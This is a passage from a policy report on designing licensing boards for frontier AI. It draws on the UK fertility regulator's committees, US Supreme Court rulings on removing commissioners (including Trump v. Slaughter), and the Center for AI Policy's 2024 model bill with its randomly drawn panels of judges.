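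An equivalent rule for AI would stop anyone who used to be an engineer at a frontier lab, or who invests in one, from chairing the regulator. This could make decisions less accurate, but experts have no special authority on whether a risk is worth taking. Fertility medicine is also a small field, so a majority of professionals would be licensing their own colleagues and competitors.

The minister can remove a member only for six months' absence or for being unable or unfit to do the job. This protection is fairly weak, since a minister who dislikes a member can wait for the three-year term to end.

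The full Authority sets policy and leaves applications to committees and staff. Under the HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026), one employee can approve a change to a clinic's name or address, and a panel of three employees can grant and renew ordinary treatment licences. The Licence Committee handles new research licences, suspensions and controversial cases, while a separate Statutory Approvals Committee rules on the most sensitive treatments. Staff who are unsure whether a case belongs with the panel or the Licence Committee should normally send it to the panel. Staff therefore decide most routine licences, even though the HFEA is known for its lay members. The HFEA gave staff this role in 2009 to get timely and consistent decisions, according to *HFEA announces new Appeals Committee members and streamlined licensing arrangements*.

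The Licence Committee has up to seven members and a quorum of three, and it decides by simple majority. If only three attend, two can grant a licence, and the membership rules don't require either of them to be a lay member. A tied vote neither grants nor revokes a licence. Members who attend cannot abstain. A similar rule at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would have made it harder for commissioners to let the chairman's Yucca Mountain instruction stand by not voting on it.

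### From inspection to appeal

An HFEA inspector writes a report with a recommendation, and the applicant can normally comment on it before the committee sees it. Members receive the papers a week ahead and may not discuss the case outside the meeting. A legal adviser attends every Licence Committee meeting and must speak up if the committee seems about to make an error. If the committee rejects an adviser's advice, it has to record why and tell the applicant.

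The committee must give reasons for every decision, including the facts it found and what it took into account, and the HFEA publishes the minutes. The minutes usually leave out how each member voted unless a member asks for it to be recorded, so an outsider can read the committee's reasoning but may not learn whether any members disagreed with it. The nuclear commissioners' published votes on Vogtle revealed more about disagreement.

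Before refusing a licence, the committee must send the applicant a notice and allow 28 days for a reply. If the applicant wants to argue the case, different people hear it, and normally none of them are members of the Authority. The applicant can then appeal to a committee of lawyers, lay people and professionals, described in the HFEA's *Appeals Committee*. After that, the applicant can go to the High Court, but only on a point of law.

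Challenges to the Licence Committee's decisions sometimes succeed. The committee refused to renew one clinic's licence after a patient, while sedated, signed a form donating some of her eggs, but the clinic won its appeal (Express & Star, 2015). In 2023 the Appeals Committee found that the Licence Committee had been unfair to suspend several centres' licences without warning them that it was considering this (HFEA, 2023). It ruled about a month after the centres asked it to reconsider.

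Only an applicant or licence holder can demand reconsideration, so nobody can challenge a wrongful grant this way. Appeals can also delay new safety conditions. In 2013 the High Court ruled that the HFEA could not bring a new licence condition into force until the whole appeal process had finished (WLR Daily, *Regina (Assisted Reproduction and Gynaecology Centre and another) v Human Fertilisation and*, 2013). Under that rule, an AI regulator could suspend a three-month training run but probably couldn't add a condition to it in time.

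### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria supply a cell's energy and carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause muscle weakness, heart disease and early death. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the parents' main genetic material into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria. The child then has DNA from three people, though very little from the donor.

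Researchers at Newcastle University asked the government to allow mitochondrial donation in 2010. The HFEA convened a panel of scientists, which reviewed the evidence three times by 2014. The panel found nothing to suggest that the techniques were unsafe, but wanted more experiments before anyone used them on patients. Parliament went ahead in February 2015, when the Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128 and the Lords voted 280 to 48 against an attempt to block them (Law & Religion UK, *Mitochondrial donation approved in UK law*, 2015).

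The regulations settled most of the broad moral questions, according to the Department of Health's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015* (2015). They permitted two techniques, and only for preventing serious mitochondrial disease. Under the regulations, the donor is not legally related to the child and cannot withdraw consent once the parents' genetic material is in the donated egg or embryo. People who answered the government's detailed consultation questions had split evenly on whether the children should be able to identify their donors. The regulations don't allow this, so no committee has to decide it for each family.

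Parliament left the HFEA to judge whether a clinic was competent and whether each patient faced a significant risk of having a seriously ill child. The HFEA also decided when the techniques were ready. It told clinics to wait for further advice from its scientists, and in 2016 it permitted "cautious" use.

That decision also involved a value judgment. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to HFEA decision to permit the clinical use of mitochondrial*, the Lancaster University lecturer David Clancy pointed out that a woman can avoid passing on faulty mitochondria by adopting or using a donor egg. The new treatment lets her have a genetically related child, but it carries some risk because a few faulty mitochondria can be transferred with her genetic material and multiply. Clancy argued that the HFEA must have put a value on the genetic link to conclude that the risk was worth taking. Parliament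 had allowed families to pursue this benefit but hadn't decided how much risk was acceptable. An AI law that used the phrase "acceptably safe" would leave the same question open.

Newcastle's fertility centre got the first clinic licence for mitochondrial donation in March 2017. The Statutory Approvals Committee then considered each patient's case separately. No more than five members sit at a meeting, a legal and a specialist adviser usually attend, and the chair has a casting vote. The committee gave its first two approvals nearly a year after the clinic was licensed, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Women selected for mitochondrial donation in UK*. By July 2025 it had approved 35 patients (HFEA).

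The committee approved every application it considered up to October 2021, by which time 24 patients had permission, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament. The committee may add little, but this record doesn't prove it. A committee that refused one application in ten on average would still approve 24 in a row about 8% of the time, and Newcastle's doctors knew the legal test and presumably sent only strong cases.

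In 2025 the Newcastle team reported eight births, all of healthy children. In the newborns' blood, the share of faulty mitochondrial DNA ranged from undetectable to 16%. For years before that, the public could find out how many patients had approval but not how well the treatment worked. In July 2023 the chair of the HFEA's scientific advisory committee noted that, as far as anyone there knew, Newcastle still hadn't published the research it had presented in January 2022 (HFEA (2023)). The risks are still in dispute. UA.News' *New UK data raise questions about MRT risks*, which summarises a STAT News report, quotes the geneticist Bert Smeets, who thinks people wrongly see the procedure as completely safe.

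### Complaints about the regulator

Eight years passed between Newcastle's request and the first patient approvals, and clinics abroad used the technique in the meantime. Sarah Norcross, who runs the charity Progress Educational Trust, called the government's progress before the 2015 vote "frustratingly slow", but later defended the HFEA's pace as a way to ensure high standards. Scientific reviews, consultation and legislation took up most of the eight years, before any licence committee had a case to vote on. The Statutory Approvals Committee usually meets monthly, and waiting for a meeting would matter more to an AI company with idle chips than it did in this case.

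The fertility doctor Robert Winston told the House of Lords in June 2026 that his laboratory had received a "fantastic review" one year and a "terrible review" the next, although it had changed nothing that the first inspectors had praised (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 4th June 2026*, 2026). He said that some of the second group worked in private practice and were jealous, and that his closest colleague gave up embryo research as a result. This is one man's account of his own laboratory, but it shows a plausible way that rivals could capture a regulator. Although lay members can outvote a rival on the committee, they can't easily detect one who helped to write the inspection report.

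Inspections can also miss problems. After a visit in February 2023, the HFEA rated the Homerton Fertility Centre in London four out of five and extended its licence to 2026. Between May and December that year, the clinic detected three incidents involving frozen eggs and embryos, and the HFEA suspended its licence in March 2024. The HFEA let the clinic reopen in stages from August, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Homerton Fertility Centre to start phased reopening after investigation* (2024). The HFEA's general defence is that treatment is very safe, with incidents in fewer than 1% of the more than 100,000 cycles of treatment, storage or donation in 2024/25.

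The worst dispute involved Mohamed Taranissi, whose clinic had the best success rates in the country. In January 2007, HFEA teams, with police, made surprise inspections of his two London clinics to investigate claims that patients had been treated without a valid licence. In June the HFEA conceded that it had given magistrates too little evidence for the search warrants. The High Court ruled the raids unlawful but rejected the claim that the HFEA had acted for an improper purpose, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Raids on IVF clinics ruled unlawful*. *Fertility society calls for investigation into UK regulator's action after search warrants* (Dyer, 2007) reported that the case could have cost the regulator more than £1 million.

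A month later, the HFEA's licence committee ruled that Taranissi could no longer be his main clinic's "person responsible", the individual who answers for everything done under its licence. He got permission to challenge this in court, and in 2008 the HFEA dropped the matter, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK's fertility watchdog drops Mohamed Taranissi allegations*. The doctors' professional society said the HFEA had lost the trust of the clinics it regulated. Peter Braude, a professor of obstetrics, thought it had acted in good faith but been careless with the formalities.

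The licence committee may have judged Taranissi fairly, but it belonged to an agency that had just lost to him in court. Under the original *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, his appeal would have gone to the Authority itself; the separate Appeals Committee dates from 2009. Having several people vote doesn't reassure an applicant much if they all belong to the body that investigated the case.

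Another complaint is that the committee can't fine a clinic, and can suspend a licence or impose conditions only if it has, or suspects, grounds to revoke the licence, according to the HFEA's discussion paper *Regulatory reform* (2022). A clinic with moderate failings may therefore face either a warning or a sanction that could close it. The HFEA proposed changes in 2023, including fines, but the government said in June 2026 that it had no time for them in the current session of Parliament, according to Mondaq's *House Of Lords Debate On Fertility Treatment Regulation*. Winston wants to go further and treat IVF as ordinary medicine because he considers the HFEA no longer fit for purpose.

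### Public trust

The evidence that lay members or published reasons increased public trust in embryo licensing is thin. A statement on the 2016 decision, quoted by BioEdge, credited the British approach with "maintaining public trust", but gave no measure of that trust. It described the approach as testing public opinion, putting the issue to Parliament and monitoring the research, and didn't mention lay members. The HFEA's 2012 consultation found support for mitochondrial donation if it was carefully regulated, which doesn't show support for a particular kind of committee. Of the 1,857 responses to the government's 2014 consultation, 83% only stated support or opposition, and organised campaigns had clearly inspired many of them.

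Britain also used all these methods at once, so it is hard to separate the effect of lay voting from the effect of parliamentary debate. Ruth Deech, a former chairwoman of the regulator, told the Lords that her school hadn't taught the facts of life, and that her job had been to explain the science and its ethical problems in language everyone could understand. A lay chair may do that better than a specialist, whether or not lay votes change any decisions.

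Published reasons give a refused applicant something specific to appeal against, and they let a local newspaper report exactly what a committee thought a clinic had done wrong.

### Small cases and large ones

More than 52,000 people had IVF in Britain in 2023. The HFEA can compare decisions across many small cases and correct its standards, and a mistake about one patient harms one family. It could begin mitochondrial donation with one clinic and two patients, and stop if the early results were bad. An AI regulator would have far fewer cases, and any one of them could affect millions of people. Testing a model at set points during training is the closest equivalent to starting with two patients.

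The HFEA's two-stage system would be easier to copy. The HFEA licenses a clinic for up to five years, and for certain treatments the clinic also needs permission for each patient. An AI regulator could license developers in the same way and have a committee vote only on the largest training runs.

Parliament's fixed rules are harder to transfer to AI, which changes much faster than embryology. Since 1990 the law has barred scientists from keeping an embryo in the laboratory beyond 14 days, and no committee can allow it. But Parliament has updated the Act by statute only once, in 2008, and the law now fits poorly with online clinics and laboratory-grown models of embryos. For AI, a legislature could more safely set fixed rules on questions that change slowly, such as how large a risk of mass casualties is tolerable, and leave the choice of tests to the regulator.

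Secrecy would also limit what an AI regulator could publish. The HFEA can withhold patients' identities and some commercial information without hiding much of its reasoning. But the file on a frontier training run might describe weaknesses in the developer's security, or ways to make the model do something dangerous. Lay members would need security clearance to read it, and everyone else would get an edited version. Those members could at least tell the public whether the edited version was a fair account of the decision.

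## Trump v. Slaughter: US commissions without protection from dismissal

A British minister can remove a member of the embryology authority only on a few grounds. For ninety years, US law let Congress give many commissioners similar protection. A president could choose commissioners but couldn't easily dismiss them over a vote. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ended this protection for most federal commissions. A new AI commission could still have five members, but the president could probably dismiss any of them for any reason.

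### One director or several commissioners

The US Constitution sets out how the president appoints senior officials, but it doesn't mention removing them except by impeachment. In Myers v. United States (1926), the Supreme Court ruled that a president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. It added, more broadly, that presidents must be able to remove the officials who carry out the laws for them.

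Nine years later the Court made a large exception. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt gave no such cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In Humphrey's Executor v. United States (1935), the Court unanimously ruled against the president. It reasoned that FTC commissioners worked partly like legislators and partly like judges, so Congress could protect them from dismissal at will. Congress later created dozens of commissions on this basis.

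After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress gave the same protection to a single person, the director of the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In one early case, a judge inside the bureau recommended that the mortgage company PHH give up $6.4 million. The director, Richard Cordray, raised the amount to $109 million, and PHH sued.

Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, wrote in a 2016 opinion that the bureau's structure was unconstitutional, and he dissented in 2018 when the full appeals court upheld the structure. He argued that the president checks an ordinary department head and protected commissioners at least check each other, but a protected single director faces neither check. A commissioner must persuade colleagues and often compromise with them, and one who loses can publish a dissent that alerts Congress and the public. Kavanaugh also thought a commission was harder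 to capture.

In Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2020), the Supreme Court reached the same conclusion by five votes to four. The bureau remained in place, but the president could now dismiss its director at will. Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that Congress could instead solve the problem by turning the bureau into a commission. In Collins v. Yellen (2021), the Court applied the rule to the single director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, even though that agency had narrower powers. The Court did not automatically cancel the directors' past actions, and the challengers had to show that the unlawful protection had harmed them. A licence would therefore probably remain valid after a ruling that the official who granted it was unlawfully protected from dismissal.

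So for six years, anyone drafting an AI law who wanted the regulator to have some legal independence from the White House had to choose a commission rather than a single official.

### The ruling against Slaughter

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued, and a district court ordered the government to reinstate her because *Humphrey's Executor* had dealt with the same agency and the same clause. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

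Writing for the majority, Roberts began with the Constitution, which gives executive power to one president. The president needs officials to help run the government, but the power they use still belongs to the president. If they could use it against the president's wishes, the president would no longer control it, so Roberts concluded that the president must be able to dismiss them at will. He also relied on a 1789 debate in Congress, when members set up the first departments and accepted that the president could remove their heads.

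The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases itself and takes companies to court. The majority considered all three powers executive and held that an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a law against private parties. An AI commission that refused a company permission to train a model would almost certainly be exercising executive power.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied that no clause in the Constitution gives the president unlimited power to dismiss officials. Congress creates these offices, and since 1887 it had repeatedly protected commissioners from dismissal in laws signed by presidents of both parties. She named the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies that the ruling would probably bring under the president's control.

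Formally, the decision covers only the FTC. But in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Congressional Research Service advises Congress that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of commissions without cause. In *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), DLA Piper also interprets the decision as covering the heads of most independent regulatory agencies.

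Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about its consequences. Congress had let commissions write rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it expected them to be independent, and the president now controls those powers too. Gorsuch imagined a business out of favour with the White House that escapes an investigation by one agency, only for a second to ban its trade practices and a third to bring a case against it. An AI developer could be in a similar position if it needed a training licence, export licences and government contracts from officials who answer to the same president.

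### The exception for the central bank

On the same day, the Court protected one commission, the board of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the law allows the president to remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss one of them, Lisa Cook, over allegations that she had made false statements on mortgage agreements before taking office. No president had previously tried to dismiss a governor in the bank's 111-year history.

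In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court let Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continued. The majority, again led by Roberts, held that the president should have told her the evidence against her and given her a chance to respond. It also upheld the governors' protection from dismissal. It did not decide whether the allegations were true or whether they would justify dismissing her.

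The exception depends on history because the majority saw the Federal Reserve as a successor to two early national banks. The first Congress chartered one in 1791 and left it to directors accountable to private shareholders, and the second was founded in 1816. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), other agencies might have to find similar precedents from the founding era. An AI regulator would struggle to find one.

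The practical reasons for protecting a central bank seem to apply fairly well to AI licensing. Politicians may want cheap credit before an election, just as they may want an impressive new model before a rival country has one, and the harm from either could come later. But the Court did not protect every agency whose work involves such temptations. Sotomayor asked why monetary policy should be the only exception. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the Slaughter majority but dissented in Cook, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings.

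### When dismissals leave too few members

Presidents can also stop a commission from acting by dismissing enough of its members. In January 2025 Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board, which settles disputes between employers and unions. This left two members, and the board needs three to decide appeals. Apart from a short period when a court reinstated Wilcox, it lacked that number until the Senate confirmed new members that December. Regional offices went on investigating complaints and holding union elections, but if the losing party appealed, the case had to wait.

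The board couldn't safely keep deciding cases without a quorum. It had done so once before, when two members decided almost 600 cases in a little over two years, and in 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that they had no power to decide any of them. A company that got a training licence from an AI commission without a quorum would risk losing it in the same way, possibly after paying for the training run.

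The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, lost its quorum in 2025 after the dismissal of Cathy Harris and the retirement of a colleague. Its staff judges still issued first decisions, but nobody could rule on petitions for review by the full board until October. Many people had reason to want a ruling, because the administration was dismissing large numbers of federal employees at the time. Unfilled vacancies can also leave a board without a quorum. The same board went even longer without one between 2017 and 2022, because the Senate hadn't confirmed new members, and more than 3,000 cases built up.

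The loss of a quorum also hindered the president at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the laws against workplace discrimination. Trump dismissed two Democratic members in January 2025. The remaining Republican, whom he had put in charge, wanted to withdraw harassment guidance that the commission had approved in 2024, but couldn't do so without a vote. The commission regained its quorum in October and withdrew the guidance in January 2026.

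Some agencies keep operating with very few members. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports dismissals of Democratic members at agencies that protect people from workplace discrimination and unsafe products. Dismissals and a resignation left the five-seat Consumer Product Safety Commission with one commissioner by the end of August 2025, but it continued to announce recalls. The FTC had only two commissioners when the Court ruled, but its rules define a quorum as a majority of the members in office, so vacancies don't prevent it from acting.

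The effect of dismissals would therefore depend heavily on how the quorum rule is worded. If an AI statute required three members to take part, the president could halt all licensing by dismissing three of the five. If it required only a majority of those in office, the president could reduce the commission to one loyal member, who would then decide alone without the public scrutiny a named administrator would get.

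If a commission lost its quorum, no new training run could begin, which would suit companies that already had licences and anyone who wanted a pause. But the commission also couldn't revoke a licence or stop a dangerous run, so the statute would need to let one official issue emergency orders without a quorum, much as Carter's 1980 plan did for the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

### What an AI commission could still offer

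Congress keeps much of its control over how a commission works. It can set a quorum and require more than a bare majority, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules about agency procedure. Such rules could require members to publish their votes, reasons and dissents. The Senate must still confirm members. The president can dismiss members despite these controls, but some of them limit what the president gains by doing so.

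Suppose a new president inherits a five-member AI commission with two members from the president's party and three from the other. Three members make a quorum, and everyone votes with their party. The table shows what happens as the president dismisses members of the other party, first if a licence needs a majority of those present and then if it always needs four votes.

| Opponents dismissed | Members left | Majority of those present | Four votes always needed |
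|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 and 3 | Opponents control licensing | Both parties must agree |
| One | 2 and 2 | A tie blocks any licence | All four must agree |
| Two | 2 and 1 | President's party controls licensing | No licence is possible |
| Three | 2 and 0 | No quorum | No licence is possible |

Under the ordinary rule, the president can gain control by dismissing two people, without needing the Senate to confirm anyone. Under the four-vote rule, dismissals can block a licence but can't produce one, because an empty seat has the same effect as a vote against. If the law also prevents any party from holding more than three seats, the president needs at least one vote from outside their own party to license a run. This is probably the most useful protection a commission can still have against a president who wants to help a favoured company.

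It gives no protection against a president who wants to block a company, and it causes more safe runs to be refused when seats are empty. In the earlier example, where each member wrongly rejects 20% of safe runs, a five-member board that needs four approvals refuses 26.3% of them. With one seat empty, the other four must all agree, and the board refuses 59%. With two seats empty, it can't reach four approvals and refuses every run. A statute could discourage presidents from leaving seats empty by setting deadlines for nominations, though it is hard to see how anyone would enforce them. It should also avoid granting licences automatically when the commission misses a deadline, because a president could then get a licence approved by dismissing the members who were about to refuse it.

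Staggered terms remain lawful and limit how long a member can stay, but they no longer guarantee that the member will stay that long. They still have some use, since a president who wants to avoid the publicity of a dismissal may wait for a term to end, and every new term requires another Senate vote. Members can also still lawfully dissent. They risk dismissal if they do, as members of the nuclear commission have since Christopher Hanson was dismissed, but dismissing someone just after a dissent would draw attention to what it said.

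Several other arrangements are legally uncertain:

- Party limits. Take Care's *The Constitutionality of the 5-5-5 Supreme Court Plan*, which predates the ruling, observed that courts had never held such limits unconstitutional. But Roberts wrote that Congress can't saddle presidents with people they cannot work with, and a future challenger could use this against limits on whom the president may appoint.
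- Protected panels. Older cases allow some protection for lower-ranking officials whom a department head appoints. A panel that decides licences under a secretary's supervision might qualify, but the Court left open whether those cases are still good law.
- A protected appeals tribunal. The Court also left open whether judges on specialised bodies such as the Tax Court can keep their protection. A tribunal that only heard appeals over AI licences might fit the same category.
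- Advance notice. Congress requires presidents to give it 30 days' notice before removing an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. A similar rule for commissioners would give Congress time to object, but a court might decide that even a delay interferes with the president's power.

Congress might also be able to protect advisers from dismissal while leaving the licensing decision to officials whom the president can dismiss. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work. A board of protected experts could examine each large training run and report to Congress, without voting on the licence. The president would find it harder to silence than the FDA's advisory committees, which the agency's leaders stopped calling in 2025. But if the board could force companies to hand over data, a court might conclude that it was exercising executive power.

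The staff's job security may matter more than the commissioners', because every commissioner reads the staff's report. The ruling doesn't directly address civil servants, but the law professor Gillian Metzger told the ABA Journal that its language was exceptionally broad, and the journal reported that the ruling could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. Gorsuch also pointed to a 2026 regulation that removes ordinary job protection from tens of thousands of positions. If the engineers who review a training run can be fired for an unwelcome finding, adding commissioners won't help much.

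Congress can't safely write the old protection from dismissal into a new AI law. When the Supreme Court strikes down such a clause, it usually leaves the rest of the statute in force, so the president would get all the licensing powers without the limits Congress had attached to them. Congress would find it difficult to take the powers back, since the president could veto the attempt. It could prepare by stating in the statute what happens if the protection is struck down, or by letting the licensing powers expire after a few years unless it renews them.

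### Do party limits change who gets appointed?

More than half of the federal government's multi-member agencies limit how many members can come from one party. Critics have long suspected that presidents get round these limits by appointing friendly members of the other party. Feinstein and Hemel (2018), in *Partisan Balance With Bite*, tested this with data on 578 people six presidents appointed to 23 agencies between 1979 and 2014. They estimated the appointees' political views from their donations to candidates.

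Partisan balance requirements made a real difference to appointments, and the effect grew over time. President Carter often chose fairly moderate Republicans, and Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush often chose centrist or conservative Democrats. From the mid-1990s, presidents mostly appointed people who were typical of the opposing party. *Partisan Balance Requirements From Carter to Obama (and Trump)*, a 2017 blog post by Feinstein and Hemel, gives the example of Richard Glick, whom Trump nominated to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Glick was working for Senate Democrats at the time and had a long record of donating to Democratic candidates.

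Presidents may choose genuine opponents because the Senate forces them to, or because few qualified liberal Republicans or conservative Democrats remain. Feinstein and Hemel think the second explanation is more likely. If the Senate were responsible, the effect should be strongest when the other party controls it, but they found no such pattern.

They said they had measured who gets appointed, not whether mixed commissions make better decisions. The studies of group polarisation and of appeals judges give some reason to hope that they do. Members from the other party may also warn Congress when a commission goes wrong, as four nuclear commissioners from both parties did in 2011. But the two parties might not disagree about AI in any consistent way, so a commission's three Republicans and two Democrats could all admire the same company.

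Party limits can also help a new president gain a majority sooner. Without a limit, a president who inherits a five-member commission made up entirely of opponents and fills one seat a year needs three years to appoint a majority. If no more than three members can come from one party, the president needs to replace only one opponent, which takes a year and a half on average if the seats open in random order. Feinstein and Hemel therefore thought the limits were less threatening to a new president than they seem.

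All their data come from a time when presidents generally expected commissioners to serve out their terms. A party limit caps the seats one party can hold but doesn't require anyone to fill the others. Sotomayor pointed out that a president can now dismiss every member from the other party, as happened at the FTC. The limit has much more effect when the commission can't act without those members' votes.

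### Answering to the president

The majority in Slaughter thought that letting the president dismiss officials at will makes government more accountable. Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's argument that putting several people in charge "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility." If a protected commission licenses a training run that ends in disaster, voters can't remove the commissioners, and the president can truthfully say that someone else made the decision. Kavanaugh made a similar complaint in a 2011 case about the Yucca Mountain waste site, where a commission outside the president's control made the final decision on the licence. Roberts added that protected officials are still subject to politics because they become more dependent on Congress.

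Sotomayor accepted that accountability to the president is valuable, but thought stability and impartiality matter too. She also denied that protected commissions were ever beyond a president's influence. The president usually picked the chair, had a say in the budget, and could remove members for neglect or misconduct. The FTC's priorities had changed noticeably from one administration to the next. She thought the old system balanced these influences against the danger that officials would use their powers to reward a president's friends and punish a president's enemies.

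Elections seem a rather weak form of accountability for AI licences. Voters choose a president once every four years, on many issues, and are unlikely to change their vote over one company's permit. A president in a second term can't run again. The majority's argument is stronger on how much risk the country should accept, which voters could understand, than on whether a particular company's safety tests were good enough. A president has no advantage in judging those tests and may have political reasons to prefer one answer.

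Elected politicians could settle the general question and leave individual cases to a commission, as Britain does with embryology. The president could still dismiss commissioners over a case, but Congress could require the commission to publish any contact with the White House about an application. Voters could then learn whether the president had asked for a licence and hold the president responsible for it.

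## Draft AI laws that rely on panels and boards

People were drafting AI laws with panels and boards well before the Slaughter ruling. The most detailed draft came from the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, which published a complete model bill in the spring of 2024 for members of Congress to copy or adapt. The bill would have put one official in charge of a new agency but had three people drawn at random decide each permit, much as US appeals courts assign their cases.

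### The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill

The Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) announced the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act on 9 April 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz went through the bill clause by clause in *RTFB* (2024), written for his AI newsletter. The bill would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by an administrator whom the president would choose and the Senate would confirm. The administrator would appoint the judges who decide applications. The agency would write the definitions and scoring criteria and would have to update them at least once a year.

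The bill sorts AI models by how much concern they raise. A model trained with fewer than 10^24 operations starts in the lowest tier and needs no permission. Above that threshold, a developer must register its training plan and test the model every month. If the model scores 80% on any of several listed benchmarks, it counts as high-concern and training must stop. Models at or very near the frontier also count as high-concern, and every high-concern model needs permits.

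Harrow, the imaginary company from the first section, would need four permits, covering the hardware, the training run, possession of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and deployment. Since Harrow rents its data centre, the owner would presumably apply for the hardware permit. Each permit covers one specific thing, so a substantial change to the chips, the model's planned features or its users requires a new application. Developers of narrow tools, such as weather forecasting systems, could use a fast-track form of less than two pages.

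To get the training permit, Harrow would state the most capable model it intends to build and explain why that model would be safe. It would also submit a theory that predicts how the model's capabilities will develop, and a plan for what to do if the prediction fails, which could mean halting the run. The agency would score these along with Harrow's computing budget, its schedule and its precautions against the model escaping during training. Harrow would get credit for having shown that it can forecast capabilities. That seems sensible, because a developer deserves more trust if its last three forecasts were right.

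The agency would then choose three people at random to serve as "AI judges", and private technical evaluators would help them. The panel could grant or refuse the permit, attach conditions or request revisions. It would have 60 days, although the bill allows for the possibility that the agency won't have the capacity to meet that target. Four consecutive 60-day reviews would take 240 days, longer than many training runs. If a developer applied for its first three permits together and the deployment permit later, the total would fall to 120 days.

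A company that is refused a licence could appeal to a standing board, whose members stay the same from case to case and may consider the whole question afresh. After that, the company could go to court.

Under this bill, a developer that trains a model after being refused a licence commits a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. Using or improving a frontier model without ever having applied is only a misdemeanour, punishable by six months to a year. Mowshowitz disliked the incentive this creates not to apply. Drawing the panel at random would make it a little worse, since a company that fears an unfavourable panel risks less prison time by never applying.

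Individuals rather than panels would handle emergencies. The president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, suspend permits, seize model weights or stop frontier work. In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, the Center's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, told a critic that the emergency powers would lapse after two months without the president's approval, so the agency could apparently act before getting it.

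### Conflicts of interest and the deputy for the public

Under the bill's conflict-of-interest rules, the agency's senior officials could not own shares in AI companies or have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years. For three years after leaving, they could not lobby and could accept only "reasonable compensation". Mowshowitz worried about officials moving back and forth between regulators and industry, but also that these rules were too harsh.

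These rules would keep out some useful people. An engineer who left a frontier lab last year is among the people best qualified to judge whether Harrow's forecast is plausible, but would have to wait two more years to join. Higher pay, at 150% of the base rate for many posts, might attract other experts. A milder rule would let the engineer join at once but step aside from any case involving the former employer. The study of FDA advisers gives this rule some support, because the members who favoured a company were those with ties only to that company. However, the engineer would still vote on cases involving the former employer's rivals.

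The private evaluators may need stricter rules than the officials do, because all three judges would rely on their work. Any firm qualified to evaluate a frontier model is also likely to have developers as customers.

The bill's most unusual official is a Deputy Administrator for Public Interest, whose job is apparently to contest an agency head who isn't cautious enough. Jules Robins, who read the whole bill, praised it for giving a second official in the agency legal standing to do this. Britain's embryology regulator has no such official, and only applicants and licence holders can demand that it reconsider a decision. A deputy like this would also have given the NRC inspector who was worried about the Davis-Besse plant an obvious person to go to.

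A deputy could still fail in several ways. Robins feared that confidentiality rules would stop the deputy from acting, and most of the evidence about a frontier model would be confidential. A deputy who contested too many permits might also lose the job. A right to contest the administrator doesn't automatically include a right to appeal against a permit that three judges have granted, so a statute that copies the idea should expressly grant both rights.

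### Judges drawn at random

Mowshowitz's first complaint about the panels was that random selection adds randomness to the results, which is bad for companies and for safety. He is right about close cases. Suppose the agency employs nine judges, and four would grant an application while five would refuse it. All nine voting together would refuse it every time, but a random panel of three, deciding by majority, would grant it 40.5% of the time.

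The problem shrinks when most of the judges agree. If only two of the nine would grant the permit, a random panel grants it 8.3% of the time, compared with 22.2% for a single randomly chosen judge. A permanent administrator would be more consistent than either, at least until someone else took over the job. Some of the FDA's reversals in 2026 came from that kind of change.

In exchange for the unpredictability, the agency gets some protection against capture. A company that faces a permanent panel of three needs to win over two people. If the agency instead draws the three at random from nine judges, a company that has won over two of the nine has only an 8.3% chance of a majority, because both must be drawn. It would need to win over five to have a better than even chance. A random draw also removes the influence of whoever would otherwise pick the panel, but it doesn't stop an administrator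 from appointing nine friendly judges.

An agency could keep most of this protection and remove most of the unpredictability by letting a panel decide alone only when it is unanimous, and sending split decisions to all nine judges. In the close case above, the chance of a grant would drop from 40.5% to 4.8%, but five out of six such cases would go to all nine judges. That might be tolerable for a few dozen frontier training runs a year. It would probably be too slow if each model needed four permits, plus another for every substantial change.

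Mowshowitz also saw no easy answer to resubmissions, which could let a company keep trying new panels. Sending a revised application back to the same three judges would prevent this and save time, because they would already know what they had objected to. It would also partly provide the collaborative process Mowshowitz wanted, in which a developer and its regulator work on a safety plan together instead of treating it like an exam.

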